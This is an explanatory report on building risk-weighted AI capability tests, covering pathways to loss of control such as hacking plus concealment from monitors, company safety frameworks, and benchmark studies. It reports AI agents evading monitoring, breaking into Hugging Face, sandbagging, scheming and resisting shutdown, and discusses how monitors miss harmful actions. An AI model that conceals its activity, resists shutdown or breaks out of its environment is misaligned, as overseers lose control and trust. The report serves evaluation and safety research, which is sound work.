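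These incidents show that agents can cross boundaries during ordinary tasks without trying to escape. They don't show that any agent planned to escape, and none led to a lasting loss of control. In most of them, crossing the boundary helped the agent finish its task or seemed to be part of the task. If an agent weakened the monitoring it was under when doing so didn't help with its task, that would be stronger evidence of a tendency to evade oversight. OpenAI says it is now testing its models for this tendency.

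## How would tasks be weighted by risk instead of economic value?

A risk weight reflects how much competence in a domain would raise the chance of a harm such as active loss of control. Government statistics include wages but not risk weights, so designers need a threat model that spells out the pathways to harm, an estimate of how likely each pathway is, and test results for every step. They also can't just add up successes in separate kinds of work, as an economic index does, because an AI has to succeed at every step of a pathway.

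### Two ways to combine the same scores

The economic index is the sum of w × s across domains, where w is a domain's share of wages and s is the model's success rate. The risk index adds up pathways instead:

risk index = sum, over every pathway *k*, of p(*k*) × s(step 1) × s(step 2) × … × s(last step)

Here, s is the model's success rate on tasks that represent each step, and p is the probability that an AI attempts the pathway in a setting where only a lack of ability could stop it. So p depends on the model's propensities, access and permissions, which capability tests don't measure. To compare models on ability alone, an evaluator can use the same values of p for every model, scaled to add up to 1, as pathway weights.

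A domain's risk weight is how much the risk index rises for each unit of improvement in that domain. If no pathway uses the same domain twice, the formula is:

risk weight of *d* = sum, over every pathway *k* that uses *d*, of p(*k*) × the success rates on the pathway's other steps

Suppose an economy has only four kinds of work, and two models have been tested on all four. "Concealment" means hiding unauthorized activity from monitors.

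| Domain | Share of wages | Model A's success rate | Model B's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Persuasion | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Hacking | 0.049 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Concealment | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Suppose also that the threat model has two pathways. In one, an AI breaks into its developer's servers and hides there, which takes hacking and concealment. In the other, an AI makes itself useful to an organization and then talks the staff into giving it more and more control, which takes office work and persuasion.

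| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Economic index | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Hacking-and-concealment pathway | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Office-and-persuasion pathway | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| Risk index with equal pathway weights | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Model A is far ahead on the economic index, but the two models tie on the risk index if the pathways count equally. If the hacking pathway gets a weight of 0.6, Model B scores 0.42 and Model A scores 0.31. If it gets 0.4, Model A scores 0.45 and Model B scores 0.34. Two experts who accept the same test results could therefore disagree about which model is more dangerous if they have different views on how an AI would be most likely to escape control.

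### Why a product behaves unlike a sum

The economic index is a sum, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Model A gets 0.63 of its 0.84 from office work, so its poor hacking barely matters. The pathway score is a product, so one missing capability is enough to block the pathway. If Model B could not conceal its actions, its economic index would fall by only 0.0007, but its score on the hacking pathway would fall from 0.56 to zero.

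A domain's risk weight also depends on what else the model can do. The next table gives the example's risk weights when both pathways count equally.

| Domain | Share of wages | Risk weight for A | Risk weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Persuasion | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Hacking | 0.049 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Concealment | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

If B's success rate at concealment rose from 0.7 to 0.8, its economic index would rise by 0.0001 and its risk index by 0.04. The same ten-point gain would raise A's risk index by only 0.01, because A is poor at hacking and has less use for concealment. A developer would therefore have to recalculate the risk weights for each model, rather than publish one permanent list as a statistics agency can with wage shares.

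Within a pathway, the step where the model is weakest gets the largest weight, because an improvement there would do the most damage. This weighting also means that the index can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. If A's success rates at hacking and concealment both rose from 0.2 to 0.4, its score on that pathway would go from 0.04 to 0.16. Another rise of 0.2 in each would bring it to 0.36, and one more to 0.64. A linear extrapolation from the first gain would predict only about 0.40 by then.

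Multiplying scores would be wrong for abilities that can replace each other, as hacking and persuasion often can, so those abilities belong in separate pathways. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, describes a simpler method with the same structure. It treats each combination of capabilities that could carry out a threat as a set of minimum requirements, and a model poses the risk if it meets any one set. In its example of an AI attacking large corporate networks on its own, the ability to write deceptive emails is irrelevant by itself but becomes much more serious in a model that also has basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between computers.

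If the minimum were a success rate of 0.6 on every step, A would meet the requirements for the office-and-persuasion pathway and B would meet them for hacking and concealment. The method flags both models without anyone judging which pathway is more likely. But it can't rank the models, and it gives the same result for a model just below the minimum as for one that can do nothing.

### The independence assumption

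Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives the right overall rate only if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. In practice, it often does. A company with weak security may be easy both to break into and to hide in, so a model that succeeds at one would tend to succeed at the other. But a model that breaks in noisily may set off alarms that make hiding harder.

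The error can be large. If B succeeds at hacking 80% of the time and at concealment 70%, it could succeed at both anywhere from 50% to 70% of the time. For A, the range is from zero to 20%, so the true figure could be five times the 4% that multiplication gives. With both pathways weighted equally, A's risk index could be between 0.35 and 0.50 and B's between 0.25 and 0.55. Despite their tied scores, either could therefore have the higher true index, even among experts who agreed on the pathway weights.

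An evaluator can avoid the assumption by testing the whole pathway and recording how often the model completes it. This takes far more resources than testing the steps separately, and if the model usually fails early, the evaluator learns little about its ability at later steps. A reasonable compromise would be to test every step separately and also run a few complete pathways, to see how far the product of the step success rates is from the actual completion rate.

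### How OpenAI and Google choose their domains

AI companies set capability thresholds in a few dangerous domains instead of publishing an index that weights tasks by risk. Most of their safety policies describe capability levels that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has some of the most explicit rules for choosing domains. The company tracks a capability closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

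- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to prevent it from following.

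Three domains met all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The criteria determine whether a domain qualifies but don't assign it a weight.

Most of the abilities specific to loss of control did not qualify. OpenAI put autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) into a second group for further research. It says these capabilities either need more threat modeling before anyone can measure them rigorously, or do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. Requiring a good test is a questionable way to judge risk, because an ability can be just as dangerous when nobody knows how to measure it. The requirement does make sense for a company that has to base decisions on test results.

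Some of OpenAI's rules do resemble a mathematical product, in that they consider capabilities in combination. A model with dangerous ability in one of the three tracked domains triggers extra requirements related to long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. OpenAI also warns that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy could bypass the company's monitoring, which would compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

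OpenAI applied the top threshold, "Critical", for the first time in 2026. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that two weeks earlier, the company had said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fit the systems it was building.

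OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, comes closer to risk weighting. In it, the company says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. The company gives no numbers and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment". It leaves harmful manipulation mostly to monitoring after release.

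The document's three tiers for loss of control combine ordinary competence with evasion. A model in the second tier has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can also reliably evade detection, so a model with only one of these abilities would not qualify. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

The two OpenAI documents also cover different harms. The *Preparedness Framework* concerns harms to thousands of people, while the legal document includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Each risk weight applies to a particular harm, so changing the definition of harm could change the weights. For example, hacking might account for much more of the risk of a billion-dollar loss than of the risk that people permanently lose control of AI.

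Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and defines a "critical capability level" as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to do so. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research that speeds up AI development. They are closer to Irregular's sets of requirements than to a weighted sum, and the framework doesn't assign numeric weights either.

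In the same version, Google added a lower level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when Google can no longer rule out that, without additional safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. Stealth gets almost no weight in an economic index, but under this framework it can trigger a review of the whole model. Google acknowledges that its assessments are often partly subjective.

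Holden Karnofsky's "tripwire capabilities" take a similar approach. A tripwire is a level of ability, chosen with a threat model in mind, at which a developer would need safeguards it had committed to in advance. Like the company thresholds, tripwires identify what to watch for, but they don't measure how much each domain adds to the total risk.

### Thresholds phrased as a job

Some of these thresholds describe jobs. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Google's highest level for AI research if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Anthropic used to have a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only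 Anthropic researcher.

Such a threshold is an occupational test that covers only one occupation, AI research. That occupation has almost no effect on a wage-weighted score, but these companies use a model's ability to do it to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. Occupational tests can therefore measure risk well when evaluators choose the occupation for its role in a threat model.

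Jobs make awkward thresholds, though, because each job consists of many tasks. A model that can do 95% of a researcher's tasks might still be unable to hold the job, but it could greatly speed up research while people do the other 5%. In the risk index, having a person do a step the model can't do brings the success rate on that step close to 1. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an early version of this situation, in which some components of AI research were becoming automated with humans still involved, but it found no significant acceleration of the research from end to end.

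Companies can instead measure how much AI has sped up AI progress. Google has another level for a model that has already made progress substantially faster than its historical rate. OpenAI's "Critical" level of self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the speed a lagging one. It is much harder to dispute whether a speed threshold has been met, but a company that waits for it will respond only after progress has sped up.

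Anthropic has also moved away from its entry-level researcher threshold. Its 2026 Risk Reports have a section on "Risks from automated R&D", and METR published outside reviews of that section for both the February and August reports. A reasoned assessment can draw on more evidence than a threshold based on a job description, but it leaves the company more room for interpretation, which makes outside review more important.

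### The European dual-trigger proposal

Company thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes that European regulators also consider what a model tends to do when they decide whether it belongs in the AI Act's "systemic risk" class of general-purpose models. Developers of models in that class have more obligations. The study is an outside expert's advice to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

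Vanschoren's two triggers are high general capability and a demonstrated propensity for specific harms. He points out that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model somewhat behind the best ones might still help with a cyberattack. His second trigger would provide some evidence about p in the risk index.

To limit costs, Vanschoren suggests testing in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would take a fairly cheap set of capability benchmarks and efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold, and those intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would also take expensive tests for particular risks. Experts from several disciplines would together set the threshold and decide what counts as a warning sign. Vanschoren takes his risk categories from a draft of the EU's Code of Practice and doesn't weight them against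 each other.

### Attempts to put numbers on it

Explicit weights are rare. *Which AI Safety Benchmark Do We Need Most in 2025?*, an online essay, offers a set for deciding which new safety tests researchers should build. It starts from a list of risks by CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, which gives each one a rough probability and a severity score. The essay's formula is:

need for a new benchmark = probability × severity × (10 − how well existing benchmarks cover the risk, from 0 to 10)

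For loss of control, the probability is 60%, the severity is 50 and the coverage is 7, so the need is 0.6 × 50 × (10 − 7) = 90. For echo chambers, social media feeds that show people only views they already hold, the probability is 75%, the severity is 30 and the coverage is zero, so the need is 0.75 × 30 × (10 − 0) = 225. By this method, a test for echo chambers is two and a half times as urgent as another test for loss of control.

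That result depends heavily on the coverage score. If existing tests for loss of control deserved a 2 instead of a 7, the need would be 240 and the order would reverse. The severity scores are also hard to defend. AI-caused suffering on a massive scale gets 200, less than seven times the score for echo chambers. The essay calls its judgments subjective, and its main benefit is that readers can see exactly which numbers to dispute.

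The same essay proposes a broader occupational benchmark, covering physical tasks as well as office work, to test for the risk of mass unemployment. This is a sensible use of an occupational benchmark in a risk-weighted system, because the benchmark measures something closely related to the harm.

Expert elicitation is a more systematic way to get numbers. Researchers show a group of experts what a model can do, such as the hardest task it has completed on a cybersecurity benchmark, and ask how likely an attacker with that ability would be to complete a given step of a pathway. They repeat the question for different levels of ability to get an estimated probability for each possible score. Experts can also estimate p. If five of them put the chance of success at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, the average is 27% and the median is 20%. The spread is as informative as either figure, and a risk index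 that reported only the average would omit it.

For everyday harms, researchers can estimate risk partly from data. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) combine a model's failure rate on a benchmark with estimates of how often real users make the relevant kind of request and how much each failure costs. They estimate an expected annual cost of around $10,000 for a medium-sized platform, and find that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in estimated risk. Nobody has comparable data on lasting loss of control, so those estimates have to come from experts.

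| Approach | How it chooses domains | Does it assign weights? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Five criteria, all required | No |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Risk categories that reflect legal requirements | It estimates severity and probability but gives no numbers |
| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* | The minimum abilities needed for foreseeable pathways | No |
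| Karnofsky's tripwires | Ability levels connected to a threat model | No |
| Vanschoren's dual trigger | Risk categories from a draft of the EU code | No |
| *Which AI Safety Benchmark Do We Need Most in 2025?* | A list of possible harms | Yes |
| Expert elicitation | Steps in a stated pathway | Yes, as estimated probabilities |

### Can anyone check the pathways?

Risk weights can't be more accurate than the threat model they come from, and no one has seen an AI permanently escape control, so there are no actual cases to check that model against. A critic could fairly say that wage shares are at least based on wages people are actually paid.

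Wage shares indicate danger only if we assume that well-paid domains contribute more to it. That assumption is as untested as any threat model, and it is less plausible. People can also discover errors in a written pathway to loss of control. Evaluators can act as a misbehaving AI and see which steps monitoring would stop, as METR did inside Anthropic. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face show which steps agents already take. This evidence covers the beginning of a pathway much better than the end, so estimates of whether an AI could withstand a determined effort to shut it down remain largely guesswork.

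A harder problem is that the formula gives zero weight to any domain that no pathway uses. Of 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% test only for risks defined in advance, and just two test for entirely unforeseen behavior. A commenter on the essay about which benchmark to build pointed out that it had also missed a risk, AI that rapidly speeds up AI progress, which would make every other risk worse. The authors agreed and suggested raising the other probabilities to allow for it.

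An evaluator could set aside part of the weight for pathways nobody has thought of. If 20% of the weight in the invented example goes to a reserve spread evenly over the four domains, A scores 0.41, B scores 0.42, and no domain's weight can fall below 0.05. The reserve doesn't help with an ability that nobody has thought to test. For that, Yu and colleagues recommend more open-ended methods, such as automated searches for failures and experiments in which many AI agents interact.

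Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure that doesn't require a list of domains. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published figures for log-perplexity, a version of the same measure, on its internal code. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8.

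Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is a strong argument for a measure that doesn't depend on a list of known dangers.

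Perplexity has limitations too, several of which Pachocki lists. It doesn't correspond directly to success on tasks, developers use different data to measure it, and letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Models like A and B could also have the same perplexity but need very different safeguards. Perplexity would work better as a reason to examine a model more closely than as a replacement for tests of hacking or concealment.

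### How much do subjective weights matter?

The tie between A and B shows that pathway weights can decide a ranking, and experts will disagree about the weights. Safety researchers have also done little to justify the severity judgments they already make. Only 36 of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those come with a principled reason for their severity levels.

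Pathway weights matter more for comparing models with different strengths and for setting a threshold than for checking whether a developer's latest model is more dangerous than its last. They may make little difference to that check because new models often improve on their predecessors in most domains at once. Suppose a new model C matches A at office work and persuasion and B at hacking and concealment. C scores at least as high as both under any pathway weights, because a product never falls when one of its factors rises.

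An evaluator can therefore publish each pathway's score separately and show how the total changes across a reasonable range of weights. In the example, readers would learn that B is riskier if the hacking pathway deserves more than half the weight, which is more useful than a single figure of 0.38. Economic weighting is less open to dispute only when people use it to measure work, because using it to measure risk also requires a judgment about what matters.

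### Training to the test and hazardous tasks

Publishing a benchmark usually encourages developers to train their models to do well on it. A risk-weighted test may create the opposite incentive, since a high score could bring restrictions or delay a release. A developer could lower the score by removing a dangerous ability, which would be a good outcome. But the developer could also train the model to refuse or fail the kinds of tasks in the test while leaving the ability intact. The model might also underperform without anyone intending it to.

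Keeping some tasks secret helps prevent gaming, and Vanschoren wants regulators to require protections against both gaming and strategic underperformance. Changing the weights can't correct scores that understate what a model can do. If a model appears to be sandbagging, OpenAI's policy is to find a test that overcomes it or else assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability. OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of testing as a minimum, because better tools and instructions may improve the model's performance.

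The tasks can be dangerous. A realistic test of concealment might describe the weak points of a company's monitoring, and a published set of such tasks could end up in the training data of later models. Designers can often use harmless substitutes, such as a worthless file in place of a model's weights, and publish the results without the tasks. Withholding the tasks makes the results harder for outsiders to check, so someone independent should have access to the full test. These measures aren't enough in a few domains, such as the development of nuclear weapons, which OpenAI says it can't fully study outside a classified setting.

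### A broad suite plus targeted tests

Developers can use both kinds of weighting, because a change in scores on a broad suite can prompt targeted tests. Google already does something similar when it uses general capability benchmarks, among other evidence, to judge whether a new model version has improved enough to need another full assessment. It may also run light versions of its tests for dangerous abilities.

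The invented example shows why the light tests are important. If a developer ran targeted tests only on models with an economic index above 0.6, it would test A and miss B, which is much better at hacking. Vanschoren's first tier partly avoids this problem by checking every model for signs of manipulation and loss of control, whatever its general score. A few tasks on hacking and concealment would help the developer catch B. The developer would need to report those results separately from the economic index, because hacking and concealment tasks have a combined weight of only 0.05 in it.

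Any screening system also relies on someone's expectations about which models need attention. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing, the company's monitoring wasn't running on it because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, according to Pachocki's account in Constantin's report. The company now requires its new monitoring for reinforcement learning on all models above a certain capability level, which uses roughly 20% extra computing. Targeted tests could likewise apply automatically to every model above a fairly low capability level, including those whose general scores give no reason for concern.

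## How well do existing tests cover and measure the risk-relevant capabilities?

Researchers have built tests for most risk-relevant capabilities, including several that the best-known benchmarks don't cover. But most of these tests are new and run in artificial settings, and there is little evidence on how well they predict how a model would behave in other settings.

### What the best-known benchmarks leave out

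The benchmarks that AI companies report most often contain almost nothing about loss of control. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 test questions by the capabilities and propensities in the EU's Code of Practice and found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

The researchers picked five benchmarks that seemed relevant to the code from those listed in five companies' public documentation. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert-written questions. About 59% of the questions come from MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and 30% from BBQ, which tests for social bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, labeled each question with the categories it tested.

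On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concern hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact. Many count only because a wrong answer to a factual question can look like hallucination. Only 844 questions (0.4% of the total) relate to loss of control. Even this overstates the coverage, because 813 of them concern misalignment, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories. The other 31, about one in 6,300 of all questions, cover autonomy (five), self-reasoning (11) and power-seeking (15).

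Some of the labels look wrong. Gemini marked about 1,850 of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is hard to believe of an academic exam. Experts who labeled a sample of 597 questions mostly agreed with Gemini, but the sample probably contained at most one of the 31 questions on autonomy, self-reasoning or power-seeking, so it is little evidence of how well Gemini spots rare categories. The zero counts are still believable, because a written exam can't test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

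The zeros describe only the six written exams that Prandi and colleagues studied, not every test available at the time. They left out coding benchmarks because they considered them to have little direct relevance to safety, although AI research and self-replication both require programming. They also included no benchmarks in which an AI agent acts. RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's test of self-replication, had come out in April 2025, four months before their study. They acknowledge that companies also use specialized outside evaluations. The finding matters mostly for a developer that wants to satisfy regulators, because high scores on these exams would be almost no evidence about loss of control.

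### Which tests of AI agents exist now?

By March 2026, researchers had published at least 40 benchmarks that test how safely AI agents behave, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026). Six of them are mainly about autonomy and control, all from 2025 or 2026.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mainly ability or tendency? |
|---|---|---|
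| RepliBench | The component skills of self-replication | Ability |
| SHADE-Arena | Completing a hidden harmful task while appearing harmless to a monitor | Ability |
| AgentMisalignment | Avoiding oversight, resisting shutdown, sandbagging and seeking power | Tendency |
| PropensityBench | Choosing dangerous tools when they are available | Tendency |
| Scheming Propensity | Self-preservation, acquiring resources and protecting goals from change | Tendency |
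| Shutdown Resistance | Interfering with a shutdown mechanism | Tendency |

Self-replication and evading oversight, two of the three capabilities missing from the written exams, therefore have their own tests. The survey lists no test of AI development, but it leaves out benchmarks that measure only capability. Such benchmarks exist for AI research and hacking. Persuasion isn't one of the survey's ten risk categories, although a few of the benchmarks measure how AI agents manipulate one another.

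Only two of the six tests mainly measure ability. The other four help estimate whether an AI would attempt a pathway to loss of control, but they can't provide the success rates that a risk index multiplies together.

Tests of tendencies can also give very different results after a small change. In Scheming Propensity, removing one tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%, while increasing oversight sometimes raised it. In Shutdown Resistance, Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97% of trials, but that rate may not hold in a different setup.

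All six benchmarks and 28 of the other 34 in the survey run in sandboxes, isolated environments where the model's actions can't affect the outside world. Only one of the 40 uses live websites and services. Li and colleagues argue that less realistic tests make agents look safer than they are. They cite one benchmark where agents with real tools behaved unsafely in 50–86% of the vulnerable tasks, and another where an AI only simulates the tools and the failure rate was 23.9%. This comparison is weak evidence, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and the 23.9% is the result for the safest agent tested. The general worry is still reasonable, since an agent that fails to do harm because it can't operate the tools may become dangerous once it learns how.

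### Do the tests agree about which models are safe?

Capability benchmarks usually rank models in a similar order, which is why a single general factor can summarize many of them. This may not be true of safety benchmarks, since Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks in their survey and found no sign that the rankings agreed.

The AgentHarm benchmark tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal limits to reach a performance target. The table shows the rate of unsafe behavior for three of the models.

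| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of these benchmarks and the safest on AgentDojo. This makes some sense, since refusing a user's harmful request is a different skill from noticing an instruction planted in an email.

Kendall's W measures how well rankings agree. It is 1 when all the rankings match, and would average 0.25 for four random rankings. For these four benchmarks, it was 0.10. However, ten of the 11 models in the calculation scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark could hardly rank them. The result therefore comes mainly from the other three benchmarks and a small group of models. None of the four benchmarks is from the autonomy and control group, so it is unclear whether tests of replication and evading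 oversight would agree with one another.

### How strong is the evidence from these tests?

A capability may have a test that measures it badly. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that threat models connect to loss of control, and judged each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a study measures what it claims to, for example real deception instead of a memorized pattern of speech. Content validity is whether the study covers the whole property. External validity is whether the results would hold in other settings, including real use.

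Three reviewers separately scored each kind of validity as reasonable, needing caution or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. The scores and the direction of the finding together determined a grade:

- If any score was insufficient, the evidence was "speculative".
- If most scores called for caution, the evidence was "weakly plausible" when it supported the property and "weakly implausible" when it didn't.
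- If most scores were reasonable, the evidence was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 sets of scores. The reviewers combined the scores for each property and checked how the result would change with stricter or more generous scoring. The properties included goal misgeneralization, which means learning a goal that fits the training but leads to bad behavior in new situations, and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the reward that a model receives.

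| Property | Studies for and against | Grade | Grade with strict and generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative; highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 and 1 | Speculative | Speculative; weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | 1 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative; weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative; weakly plausible |
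| Reward hacking | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative; weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative; weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 and 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible; weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 and 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible; highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues give the evidence for loss of control as a whole a grade of "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The risk could be real even if the grade is low, because a low grade can mean that nobody has run a good test yet.

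The evidence on replication, for example, is graded "speculative" only because the two studies disagree. Both studies scored "reasonable" for construct validity and "caution" for the other two criteria.

Combining studies in this way ignores their age, which matters when models improve quickly. Later models usually keep the abilities found in earlier ones, but a finding that models lack an ability can go out of date within months. The negative findings on replication and situational awareness therefore most need repeating, since they come from models of mid-2025 or earlier.

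External validity was the most consistent weakness. None of its 25 scores was reasonable; 24 indicated caution and one was insufficient. Uuk and colleagues suggest that researchers may never be able to improve it much for the most dangerous properties, because the most realistic test of whether an AI can escape would be to let it try. Real incidents can fill part of this gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was more convincing evidence that they could leave a test environment than any sandboxed study could have provided. But the incident wasn't designed as an experiment, so researchers can't use it to estimate how often agents would do this.

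The choice of studies may also have made the evidence look stronger than it is. The reviewers prioritized influential work, and studies that find scheming attract more attention than those that don't.

### Can cheap tests predict failures in longer simulations?

Even a valid test of one ability may not show what happens when a model combines several. Huang and colleagues looked for a way to predict this. They gave 13 models 29 fairly cheap tasks and used the results to score each model from 0 to 1 on three factors: misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring. The overall score is

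loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Like the pathway scores in a risk index, the overall score is a product, so a model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would get 0.12. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

The researchers then tested the models on 400 simulated cases, 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios. A case counted as a failure only if the model took the harmful action and a monitor, another AI model, missed it. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.84 with their average failure rates, so the scores account for about 71% of the variation in failure rates between models.

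The scores were much worse at predicting which scenarios a given model would fail. Across all 260 combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for about 32% of the variation. Some of the drop is probably noise from the small number of cases per scenario. If a model's true failure rate in a scenario is 30%, its measured rate over 20 cases will typically be off by about ten percentage points. Averaging over all 400 cases removes most of that error. A developer could therefore use the score to decide which models to examine first, but not to conclude that a model is safe for a particular use.

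The sample of 13 models is small, so the correlation of 0.84 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.95. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent, while five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and two come from DeepSeek.

A larger problem is that the predictor and the outcome overlap considerably. Huang and colleagues designed each simulated scenario around one kind of motive, one capability and one way of evading monitoring, taken from the list they used for the score. Some of the tasks behind the evasion score measure whether a model can complete a risky task without a monitor noticing, which is also part of how the researchers define a failure. A high correlation therefore partly reflects consistency between the two sets of tests. The correlation would be more convincing if a different team had written the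 scenarios without seeing the score.

Some of the motive tasks are also questionable. One counts how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and treats a higher rate as a sign of curiosity and therefore of greater risk. But asking is usually good behavior, and an AI that never asked might be more likely to exceed its instructions.

The models in the study averaged 0.71 on situational awareness, which Uuk and colleagues had graded weakly implausible in older models. The tests differ, so the scores don't prove that models have changed, but they are a good reason not to rely on the older grade. The models made much less use of this awareness, averaging 0.18 on sandbagging and 0.21 on sabotaging the monitoring.

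### How well does capability alone predict failure?

Developers could skip the tests of motive and evasion if capability alone predicted failures almost as well as all three factors together. Huang and colleagues don't report how strongly the capability score alone correlates with failure, but they conclude that capability can't fully explain the risk, mainly because some models with similar capability fail at very different rates. For example, Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than GPT-5.2, although the two are about equally capable on the researchers' tests. The researchers attribute this to a difference in evasion.

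Comparing two models can show that factors other than capability affect failure, but not how much those factors add to the prediction. The extra tests would improve the prediction only slightly if capability alone had a correlation of 0.75 with failure, but they would provide most of the predictive power if that correlation were 0.2.

The choice of models may also make capability look less important than it is. All but one of the models are fairly advanced, and they differ little in some of the abilities tested. Scores for knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, for example, ranged only from 0.58 to 0.74. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of which professional basketball player scores the most, because nearly all of them are tall. A study that included many weak models would probably find a closer relationship between capability and failure.

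The best evidence on this question comes from an experiment on a single model. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B extra training to reduce the misaligned motives it had scored highest on. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, while its average on five general benchmarks barely changed, from 86.2 to 85.7. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from the model reduced failures further, to 22%. A test of ordinary competence can therefore miss a difference in failure rate between two versions of a model.

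Part of the capability score measures ordinary work. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in software, makes up a sixth of the total. Self-replication makes up another sixth. A third of the score comes from knowledge and skills related to weapons, which many pathways to loss of control don't require.

### What occupational suites measure better

One advantage occupational suites have over tests for loss of control is that they can start from real work, as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do. Researchers who test for loss of control have to invent most of their tasks from a threat model, so any error in the threat model carries over into the test.

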